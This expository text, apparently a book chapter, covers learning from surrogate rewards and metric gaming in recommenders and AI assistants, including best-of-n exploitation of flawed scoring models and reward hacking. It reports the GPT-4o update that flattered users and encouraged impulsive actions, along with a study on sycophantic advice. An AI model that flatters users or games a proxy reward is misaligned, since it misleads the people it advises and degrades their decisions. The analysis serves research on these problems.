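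A thriller might have a gripping opening and a dull middle. Half its buyers reach the one-third mark, so the formula predicts that 35% will finish and ranks the thriller first. But if only 30% of those fast starters finish this book, the true figure is 20%. The surrogate was a good predictor for past books, but it misleads here because the thriller also affects whether buyers finish in a way that first-day reading doesn't capture. A drug that lowers cholesterol but damages the heart by another route would break the same assumption, even if cholesterol predicts heart disease well among patients who don't take the drug.

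If the assumption holds, using the surrogate can greatly reduce regret. Mann and colleagues study regret in the accuracy of forecasts, not in the choice of recommendations. They show that with $N$ items and a delay of $D$ forecasts before an outcome arrives, the regret of a program that ignores the surrogate can grow like $D\times N$. Their program predicts the surrogate and then uses it to predict the outcome, and its regret grows like $D+N$. For a thousand items and a delay of a thousand forecasts, $D+N$ is two thousand and $D\times N$ is a million, though these figures leave out the other factors in the regret.

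In simulations, the two-step program had large regret when the surrogate was pure noise, so the researchers added an item-specific correction that can make up for an uninformative surrogate. The surrogates were not always informative enough in two real datasets, one of GitHub activity and one of engagement with items from an online marketplace. The corrected version forecast better than both the plain two-step program and the one that ignored surrogates.

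### Early signals from podcast listeners

A less demanding approach treats early signals as imperfect and tracks how uncertain the outcome remains after observing them. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Impatient Bandits* for podcast recommendations at Spotify. They wanted to recommend new shows that people would still be listening to two months later, but if they waited two months for each result, they would learn nothing about a show while it was new. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) added a regret analysis and a live test in a longer paper with the same title.

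The reward is the number of days a listener plays the show in the 60 days after discovering it. For each show, the program keeps a joint probability distribution over the average engagement on each of the 60 days. It starts from a distribution fitted to past shows, which includes how strongly listening on one day, such as day 5, correlates with listening on another, such as day 50, so each new day of data also updates the estimates for all later days. To choose by Thompson sampling, the program draws one possible 60-day pattern for each show and recommends the show whose pattern has the highest total.

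With $K$ shows, the expected regret per listener on a given day is at most about

$$e^{-V}\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln K}{\sigma^2/v+n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of listeners whose 60 days are complete, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between listeners and $v$ is the variance between shows. $V$ measures how much the early signals reduce the uncertainty about a show's average reward. If the signals are useless, $V$ is zero and the formula is the ordinary bound for delayed rewards. In the first two months $n$ is zero, so without early signals the bound stays at its initial value, however many people use the service.

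In a simple case, there is one early signal, whose correlation with the final reward is $\rho$. Once many listeners have supplied the early signal and none has supplied the final reward, $e^{-V}$ falls to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Because this factor multiplies the bound, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the bound by 40%, while a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only about 13%.

Zhang and colleagues used records from September 2021 to May 2022, fitting the model on 200 shows and checking it on another 200 from a later period. The records cover 8.77 million listener-show pairs and 26 million active days, or about three active days out of 60 per pair. They found that predictions of the 60-day reward were fairly accurate after ten days. In McDonald and colleagues' experiments on Spotify data, the method found good shows much faster than programs that waited for the full reward or maximised a short-term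 proxy.

Zhang and colleagues also report an A/B test in which Spotify compared recommenders with and without these early signals. They describe the benefits as large and say the method is now a core part of a system serving hundreds of millions of people. Evidence from a live product is rare in this literature, though this evidence comes from the company's own staff and their collaborators.

The method no longer needs a surrogate that captures the whole effect, but it does require early listening to relate to later listening in new shows as it did in past ones. It would at first over-recommend a show that launched strongly and declined quickly, then correct this as data from later days arrived. A program that used only the surrogate could not make this correction. The method still targets engagement rather than welfare.

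### Paying to see some true outcomes

Sometimes the true outcome can be measured, but doing so is expensive. A toothbrush can record brushing for free, for example, while a dental examination costs money. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, consider a program that can afford to measure the true outcome for only $B$ of the $T$ people it advises. The program sees each person's surrogate, such as the brushing record, only after giving advice, so it cannot use the surrogate to choose that advice but can use it to help decide whether to measure that person's true outcome.

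Their algorithm, the *Audited Surrogate Bandit*, starts with a list of $N$ candidate policies and gives each a weight. For each person it does the following:

1. It draws a piece of advice according to the weights, with a little extra randomness for exploration.
2. It calculates how much this person's outcome would help to tell the policies apart. If all of them recommend the same advice, the outcome is no help.
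3. It sets a provisional probability of measuring the outcome, in proportion to that figure.
4. When the surrogate arrives, it raises the probability if the true outcome is still hard to predict and lowers it if the surrogate has nearly settled the matter.
5. It measures the outcome or doesn't, and updates the weights.

Measuring selectively could bias the results, so the program corrects for it. If a model predicts an outcome of $h$ and the program measures the true outcome $Y$ with probability $\rho$, it learns from

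$$h+\frac{Q}{\rho}\,(Y-h)$$

where $Q$ is 1 if it measures and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the prediction is 0.7, the truth is 0.5 and the probability is 0.25. Three times out of four the program learns from 0.7, and once from $0.7-4\times0.2=-0.1$. The average is 0.5, which is the truth. A bad prediction makes the numbers noisier but leaves their average correct.

Lee and Kosorok prove that, leaving out logarithms of $T$, the true regret against the best policy on the list is at most about

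$$\sqrt{KT\ln N}\,\Big(1+\sqrt{T/B}\Big)$$

If the program measures 4% of outcomes, the bracket equals 6 and regret still grows only with $\sqrt T$. The $2\varepsilon T$ term is gone, and the proof doesn't require a good surrogate. If the budget is instead a fixed number of measurements, $B$, the bound is roughly $T\sqrt{K\ln N/B}$, which again grows in proportion to $T$. Lee and Kosorok also show that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can avoid the $\sqrt{T/B}$ factor in the worst case. So if a program runs an initial validation study and then relies on proxy data for years, it is left with a loss per person that only further measurements of the true outcome can reduce.

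They also ask how much it helps to see the surrogate before deciding whether to measure. In their example, one of two treatments is better, but the difference shows up only in a small share $q$ of cases. For instance, the choice of treatment for a chronic illness might matter only in weeks with a flare-up. The surrogate shows whether there was a flare-up, but not which treatment is better.

A program that must decide in advance will use most of its measurements on uneventful weeks. If $q=1/(2B)$, it has at least an even chance of never measuring an informative outcome, and its worst-case regret is at least $T/(8B)$. A program that decides afterwards can wait for the first flare-up, measure that outcome and learn which treatment is better. Until then it has an even chance of using the wrong treatment, which adds an average regret of $q$ a week for about $1/q$ weeks, so its expected regret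 is at most 1/2. With 10,000 decisions and a budget of ten measurements, the first program's worst-case regret is at least 125, while the second's expected regret is still at most 1/2. Lee and Kosorok built the example to make the gap as clear as possible, and there would be no gap in a problem where the surrogate has no bearing on how uncertain the outcome is.

In simulations with 100,000 decisions and 3,000 measurements, the full algorithm had clearly lower regret than versions that ignored either the disagreement between policies or the remaining uncertainty. It also did better than using all the measurements on the first 3,000 people.

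The test closest to real use draws on KuaiRec, a dataset of short-video viewing. Lee and Kosorok used a part of it in which nearly every user has a record for nearly every video, so they could look up what would have happened if the program had picked a different video. At each of 22,417 steps, the program chose one of five videos. The surrogate was whether the person watched for more than seven seconds, and the "true" outcome was the share of the video they watched. Lee and Kosorok compared the algorithm with a version that skipped step 4, at budgets from 2% to 24% of the outcomes.

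Step 4 helped most at budgets of 4% to 8%, or roughly 900 to 1,800 measurements. At 2% the program used most of its budget on an initial phase in which it measured everything, and at 24% both versions had plenty of data. At some budgets Step 4 lowered total regret, but the final policies were about equally good, so the benefit was limited to the learning period.

A video platform already records how much of each video people watch, so the budget in this test was artificial. The share watched is also only a proxy for welfare. Health care seems a more natural use, but the model's assumptions are harder to meet there. The model assumes that measurement does not affect people, but someone with a dental examination coming up may well brush more. It also assumes that the outcome is available as soon as the program measures it, so it does not cover cases where the program must wait ten years to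 see whether cavities develop.

### Predictions as a correction for luck

A machine-learning model can supply surrogates more cheaply by predicting each person's reward from what is known about them. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* how to use such predictions even if they are badly wrong on average.

Suppose 50 people get a piece of advice and 60% of them benefit. The model had predicted from their profiles that 70% would benefit, compared with 65% for a large pool of earlier users. These 50 people were apparently 5 points easier to help than usual, so the program lowers its estimate from 60% to 55%. If the model overestimated everyone's chances by 20 points, the difference between the two predictions would still be 5 points. In practice, the program estimates from the data how much of the difference to subtract.

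With a large enough pool of predicted rewards, using the predictions multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance, as if the program had 2.8 times as many observations. Ji and colleagues build the estimate into an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule and prove that, when the gaps between the options' mean rewards are small, the main term of the regret is multiplied by about the same factor. If the correlation is zero, the main term is the same as without predictions. In their two case studies, on choosing between language models and on recommending videos, the rule consistently had less regret than ordinary UCB.

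The method can tolerate any amount of bias, but the program must observe the true reward every time it gives advice. It therefore speeds up learning from a noisy true reward but can't replace a missing one. The earlier users must also come from the same population as the current ones. The main proof assumes that predicted and true rewards jointly follow a normal distribution, though Ji and colleagues extend it to other distributions if each decision applies to a large batch of people.

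### Repairing the proxy from comparisons

People may be able to say which of two results is better even when nobody can put a number on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses such judgements to correct a designer's existing proxy. The method trains a policy on the current proxy and shows people pairs of runs, one from that policy and one from a trusted reference policy. It then learns a correction to add to the proxy so that the corrected reward agrees with their choices, and repeats the process.

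People's choices between runs usually don't show whether the proxy gave too much reward to the worse run or too little to the better one. The method is biased toward the first explanation, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that overrates something. It is also biased against changing the proxy where the proxy already agreed with people. Both biases fade over successive rounds, in case they are wrong.

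For one version of the method, the paper proves that true regret grows with $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds of comparison. The proof needs two main assumptions. The true return of a run must be a weighted sum of features that the designer knows, with only the weights unknown. People must also choose run 1 over run 2 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the true returns, so that they make random mistakes on close calls and hardly any on clear ones. If people systematically prefer runs that are worse for them, the repaired reward will reflect that preference. The bound also contains a constant that grows very fast with the range of possible returns. If the features and weights allow a value of 10 in that formula's exponent, the constant is about 22,000.

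The experiments used a simpler version, which the $\sqrt T$ result doesn't cover. A separate theorem guarantees that this version produces a policy at least as good as the reference once training has settled, provided that people's judgements contain no errors and follow a particular rule. On four simulated tasks, including the insulin and traffic tasks from earlier, the method improved on the reference policy and matched or beat every alternative by the end, usually with fewer comparisons.

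A computer generated all the preferences from the true reward, so these results don't show how well the method works with human judges. In the insulin task, a person would have to compare two whole runs of 5,760 steps each. The repaired insulin reward was better than the original but still a proxy, and when the researchers optimised it for longer than they had during the repair, the true result eventually got worse.

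### Picking the best of n answers

An assistant built on a language model can optimise a learned reward without further training. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model generates $n$ answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The scoring model is usually trained on people's preferences, and its score is a proxy for the quality of the answer.

One common measure of success is the *win rate*, the probability that the chosen answer, the highest-scoring of $n$, scores at least as high as a fresh answer from the same language model. Without ties, the fresh answer is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ answers, so it scores highest with probability $1/(n+1)$ and the win rate is $n/(n+1)$. This is 80% for four answers and 99% for a hundred. Because the same scoring model is used both to choose the answer and to decide which one wins, the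 win rate would be the same if its scores were random numbers.

Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, contrast this with an earlier result by Huang and co-authors. Under that result, if the scoring model has root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ over the language model's answers, the worst-case regret per question grows at least like $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors, up to the limit set by the range of rewards.

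A simple construction shows where the square root comes from. Suppose one answer in every $n$ is worse than the rest by an amount $e$, but the scoring model overrates it just enough to put it first. The mean square error is then $e^2/n$, so $e=\varepsilon\sqrt n$. The chance that at least one of the $n$ answers is of this kind is about 63% or more. With $\varepsilon=0.05$:

| Answers, $n$ | 4 | 16 | 100 |
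|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| True loss from one bad answer, $e$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average true loss per question | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

Each column assumes a different scoring model, the one that does the most harm at that $n$ in this construction. A real scoring model has fixed flaws, and more answers may help for a while before they start to hurt. In experiments on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, Jain and colleagues found that plain best-of-$n$ got worse beyond a certain number of answers.

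Adding random noise to the scores before choosing an answer prevented this decline, and it also protects the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the scoring model. When there are many answers to choose from, the noise has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the language model's usual behaviour. The right amount of noise depends on the size of the scoring error and on how well the language model covers good answers, which a designer may not know.

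No way of choosing can always avoid this loss. Jain and colleagues cite a proof that, for any method, there is a scoring model with error $\varepsilon$ for which the regret per question is at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt C$, where $C$ is 1 plus the $\chi^2$ distance between the language model's usual answers and those of the policy used for comparison. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and $C$ is 4, the regret is at least 0.025 per question, or 250 over 10,000 questions. Like $2\varepsilon T$, this lower bound grows in proportion to the number of questions.

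## Metric gaming in deployed recommenders and assistants

A program that shows users the highest-scoring of many answers can raise the score without improving the answers. This is a form of *metric gaming*, a term that covers three different things on live services. An algorithm may find content that scores well but does little for users. Publishers, video makers and other suppliers may work out what scores well and produce more of it. The company that runs the service may keep a metric because it suits the business, even after its own staff have reported that it serves users badly.

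Claims about the algorithm, the suppliers and the operator need different evidence. To test a claim about the algorithm, researchers can compare what it selects with what users would otherwise have seen, or with what users say they want. A claim about suppliers needs evidence that they changed their output in response to the ranking. A claim about the operator depends on what its managers knew and why they decided as they did, which outsiders usually learn only from leaked or published documents.

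Metric gaming can occur without reinforcement learning. A program that ranks posts by a fixed weighted sum of predicted clicks and comments can favour bad content, and two of the best-documented cases, Facebook and Twitter, involve rankings of this kind.

### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described the change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal company documents. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that interacting with friends and family was better for people's well-being than passively watching videos. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. The documents also show a business motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and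 staff feared that users might eventually leave.

Facebook measured the success of the change in points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the value of a like to signal that a post had made a stronger emotional impression. It then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

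The company had done some research to set these weights. KEYT, a local US news site, reports that Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. But such a survey can only cover the interactions people already have, so it can't show what kind of comments they will get once comments bring a post more readers.

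Later that year, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list about things white people say, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters criticised BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone would be worth as many points as 480,000 likes, before multipliers. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He also had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018.

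Facebook's researchers heard similar accounts from political parties. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. This is fairly direct evidence of gaming by suppliers, because the people who changed their posts explained why, though the figures are their own estimates. Hagey and Horwitz also report that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but this is harder to interpret because it covers the 15 months after violent clashes over Catalan separatism.

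According to the same documents, company researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favoured. In surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said that the quality of their feeds had fallen. One component of the algorithm, "downstream MSI", moved a post up a user's feed if people further along a chain of reshares, who could be strangers to that user, were likely to comment on it or share it.

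In spring 2020, Facebook removed that component for civic and health information, after finding in tests that this reduced the spread of false content. Staff proposed going further. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI, the metric staff had criticised.

The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had set the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

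Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied to the Journal's report that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people find ways to exploit any optimisation and that a company team works to limit the damage. The documents support part of the company's case. Time spent on the platform fell after the change, as Zuckerberg had said it would, and users found posts from close friends more meaningful. Facebook was evidently willing to lose some engagement outside the kind it had chosen as its target.

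The published accounts describe a formula with weights that staff had chosen. They don't describe a reinforcement learner.

### Twitter's feed and what its users said they wanted

Twitter, now called X, also ranked posts by predicted engagement. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited the ranking from outside the company. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then rated all the tweets in random order. Only that order was randomised, although the study is sometimes called randomised, and nobody was assigned to use one feed or the other.

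The differences below are in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological feed. A positive number means a higher rating for the engagement-ranked tweets.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the engagement-ranked feed was angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be about 70%. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the other political side and made readers feel worse about that side. Readers felt happier, but also angrier, more anxious and sadder. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to reduce those three negative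 emotions, as well as make readers happier, because Twitter wants people to come back.

Twitter's internal experiments had already shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed. But users liked the feed's tweets only slightly more overall, and liked its political tweets less. This fits the theory of inconsistent preferences, in which people act on impulses they don't endorse.

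Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry than Twitter's. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore make political bias worse. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility largely avoided the problem.

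The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and rating 20 tweets in a survey isn't much like scrolling. The audit also captured a single moment. If users had already learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking promoted such tweets, these would appear in the chronological feed too, and the comparison would understate the algorithm's effect. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, independently found that the ranking amplified emotional and toxic tweets.

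In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 US users said they held with the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring for others. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings of the values and −1 for opposite ones. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts the person followed and −0.15 for the values that the algorithm amplified.

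They suspect that replies are partly responsible. People mostly like and repost content that matches their values, but they often reply to argue. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count 27 times as much as a predicted like. Replies made up 6.8% of the engagements Epstein and colleagues recorded, but if every other engagement counted as one like, that weight would give replies about two thirds of the total score.

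This explanation remains untested. Only 149 participants supplied usable records of their own engagement. Those records covered 961 events, and 6.8% of them would be about 65 replies. The correlation was also close to zero for Republicans, at −0.04, and slightly positive in a replication, so the mismatch was mainly among Democrats.

### What happened when people switched feeds

Audits compare content, so they can't show how a feed affects its users. To measure those effects, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study.

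Among people who had used the chronological feed before, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current politics 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. An adviser can therefore keep influencing people after they stop using it, and a chronological feed may still reflect earlier recommendations.

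The experiment found no significant effect on well-being. The algorithm could still be harmful, because life satisfaction depends on many things and may not change after seven weeks with a different feed. But people used X more without a detectable gain in well-being, so the extra engagement isn't evidence that they were better off.

Gauthier and colleagues summarise a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election that replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Engagement fell, and the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. This weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking divides people in the short run. It provides little evidence about gaming by suppliers, because if Polish parties write harsher posts for everyone, people with either feed see them.

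### Reinforcement learning at YouTube and Pinterest

YouTube has changed its metric more than once. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, gave the company's account in 2021 in *On YouTube's Recommendation System*. When YouTube ranked videos by clicks, a video with a misleading title could do well, because disappointed viewers had still clicked. In 2012, the company switched to watch time. Views immediately fell by 20%, but YouTube kept the change.

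Because watch time doesn't show whether the time was well spent, YouTube added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. Few viewers answer, so a model predicts the ratings the others would have given. Goodrow's account is evidence that an operator will sometimes abandon a metric even when doing so lowers its own figures, but it is not an independent check on whether viewers benefited.

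In 2019, Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described a reinforcement-learning recommender for YouTube in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. REINFORCE is a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The recommender had to choose among millions of videos. Because it learned from records that earlier recommenders had produced, the engineers used importance weighting to correct for those recommenders' choices.

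They also had to allow for a page that shows several videos at once. Suppose the policy fills $K$ places by independent draws, and a video has probability $\pi$ in each. The chance that it appears at least once is $1-(1-\pi)^K$, and a small increase in $\pi$ raises that chance by

$$K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

times as much. With 16 places, this multiplier is close to 16 for a rare video. For a video with $\pi=0.2$, which already has a 97% chance of appearing, it is only 0.56. Multiplying each training update by this factor stops the program from pushing a few favourites ever higher and leaves room for other good videos.

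The reward counted what a user did in the several hours after a recommendation, and a recommendation that nobody clicked earned zero. In a live test, a correction for showing several recommendations at once increased watch time by 0.85%, though people watched slightly fewer videos. That is a sizeable gain for a mature service, but watch time doesn't measure whether viewers were glad to have watched.

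Critics have often said that YouTube's recommender leads people to extreme videos. Milli and colleagues point out that later studies found many viewers reaching extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Those viewers may have been looking for such content, so it is uncertain how much the recommender contributed.

In 2022, Konstantina Christakopoulou and colleagues, also at Google, used survey answers in the reward itself, in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. One neural network learns to predict satisfaction from the few answers available. A second chooses recommendations, and its reward includes the predicted satisfaction. They tested the system live on a large, unnamed commercial platform and described the results as promising for user satisfaction. The second network is still maximising a prediction, so it can raise its reward by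 exploiting the first network's mistakes, just as best-of-$n$ sampling exploits a flawed scoring model.

Other reinforcement-learning recommenders are credited with improving "satisfaction" even though users were not asked about it. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that engineers at Pinterest trained in a simulator. The company's existing model predicts how a simulated user will respond to each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of those predictions. In a live test on a video service, people watched 15.81% more videos for over ten seconds than with the ordinary recommender, and sessions with at least ten interactions were 4.71% deeper. The paper presents these results as better in-session satisfaction, but they measure engagement, which could also rise if the new policy simply made it harder to stop.

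### ChatGPT and the thumbs-up

Gaming can also affect advice in conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT writes answers rather than ranking a catalogue of items, and an answer may be advice about a quarrel, a business plan or a medicine. Users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. On 2 May it published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, which said the model would also validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

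OpenAI said that it uses several reward signals at once in reinforcement learning, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It noted that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A reward can favor flattery even if nobody intends it to. Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer earns more reward (0.76 to 0.66) if ratings make up 20% of the total, but the flattering answer earns more (0.75 to 0.70) if they make up half. The order changes once ratings pass 40%. OpenAI didn't publish its real weights.

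OpenAI released the new model after its standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users seemed to like it in a live comparison. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. A comparison based on what users like can't easily detect flattery, because people often like it. OpenAI later said it would treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a release.

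The explanation is OpenAI's own and is partly a judgement. The company published no experiment that removed only the user ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. But it acted against its own favourable test results within days, which is evidence that it wasn't protecting the metric.

Separate experiments support the view that approval is a risky reward for advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested advice on personal conflicts in two studies with about 1,600 participants in total. People who got flattering advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated that advice as better and were more willing to use the system again. A program trained on those ratings would have learned to give the advice that made people less willing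 to reconcile.

### Better matching at Netflix

Higher engagement can be a good sign, since a recommender that finds a film someone will love also increases viewing. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied an experiment with 8.56 million Netflix subscribers. Between February and April 2025, Netflix kept one group on the starting version of the recommender and gave the other group every improvement its engineers released over 60 days.

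With the improved recommender, viewing hours rose by 0.37%, or about two extra minutes a week for someone who watches ten hours. The number of different titles people played rose by 1.2%. Recommendations shifted from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, although none of the changes was designed to do this. Aridor and colleagues argue that the older system defaulted to popular titles when it had too little information about a person's tastes, and that better predictions corrected this.

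The researchers looked for signs that people liked what they watched. People gave 0.57% more positive ratings and watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes or to the end. But the share of played titles that met either standard fell slightly, and other measures of average quality showed no clear change. The recommender may have found people some good extra titles along with marginal ones they would otherwise have skipped. When they tried to separate the two, the researchers couldn't tell whether the new choices were better or worse matches than the old ones.

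The experiment is strong evidence that the changes caused more viewing, because a large number of subscribers were assigned at random, but it is weaker evidence about welfare. In the paper's model, people play a title only if they prefer it to doing something else, so extra viewing implies a benefit by assumption. The model leaves out people who watch another episode and later regret it. The test also bundled many changes, including new weights on plays, viewing time and ratings, so it can't isolate the effect of a different reward. All the paper's authors worked at Netflix.

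In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) used a statistical model of two million Netflix users to estimate how much engagement depends on the recommender. They estimate that showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce engagement by 12%, and that returning to the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would reduce it by 4%. They also estimate that matching titles to the right people explains far more of the recommender's effect than simply showing them titles, which is evidence against the view that recommenders just push content at passive viewers. But they decline to put a precise value on the benefit to users, because the same rise in viewing could have different causes, some of which benefit users more than others.

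### Training on a questionnaire at Kuaishou

The most direct way to find out whether people are satisfied is to ask them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Kuaishou did this for short videos. Below some videos, viewers see a box with the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" and can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so that people have seen enough to judge.

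Answers are rare. The box appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of viewers who see it respond, so the company gets an answer for at most one view in 10,000. If engineers simply mixed these answers with data on clicks and watch time, they would have almost no influence. Li and colleagues therefore train the system in three ways at once:

- The main model learns to rank videos by people's behaviour, as before.
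- A small additional model learns from the questionnaire alone, and the system prevents each model's data from overwriting what the other has learned.
- A further training term moves the main ranking towards videos that people called satisfying and away from those they called unsatisfying.

The last step adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains language models on people's choices between answers. This method replaces the separate reward model and trial-and-error stage of reinforcement learning with a single training formula. In tests on past data, the system generally predicted questionnaire answers better than a version of the prediction network that Christakopoulou and colleagues used.

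Li and colleagues then ran a live test for seven days on 5.1% of the traffic, in two parts of the service:

| Change compared with the existing system | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Retention over seven days | +0.04% | +0.04% |

Satisfaction and watch time rose together. If the old ranking had already maximized watch time at users' expense, a shift towards satisfaction should have reduced watch time. Apparently the old system was also failing to recommend videos that people would both watch and like, at least among those who answer questionnaires.

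This is limited evidence that welfare improved. The questionnaire supplied both the training data and the measure of success, so the answers would be likely to improve somewhat even if welfare stayed the same. The fewer than 2% who answer may differ from everyone else, and most people who left a video within seconds were never asked. Seven days is too short to see whether habits change.

A user can honestly rate each of 40 videos as satisfying and still regret the hour spent watching them. To detect that regret, Kuaishou would have to ask users about the whole session, preferably the next day, and compare the two groups' answers. The published test doesn't include such a question.

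### What a better metric costs the operator

A company has a reason to keep a bad metric only if satisfying content doesn't always raise engagement. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. In an experiment described in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from some users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. A company paid by advertisers would therefore lose money by removing toxic posts, even if its users preferred the result.

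Other changes seem to do little harm to engagement or enjoyment. Facebook's users were as active as before when the angry reaction stopped counting. Milli and colleagues cite a study in which moving hostile political posts down Twitter's feed did not reduce liking and sharing. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment that compared a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and participants enjoyed the platform as much as before. This is consistent with the result from the browser extension, because people can enjoy a service just as much while spending less time on it.

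*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarises a one-day workshop with 18 experts, whose views came mostly from experience inside the large platforms. They agreed that many platforms predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve *retention*, the share of users who keep coming back. Retention gives an operator a business reason to care about satisfaction, because people may eventually leave a service they regret using. But this protects only users who are able to leave. Retention also counts as successes people who can't stop using a service and people who stay because all their friends are there.

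## What law asks of an adviser's objective

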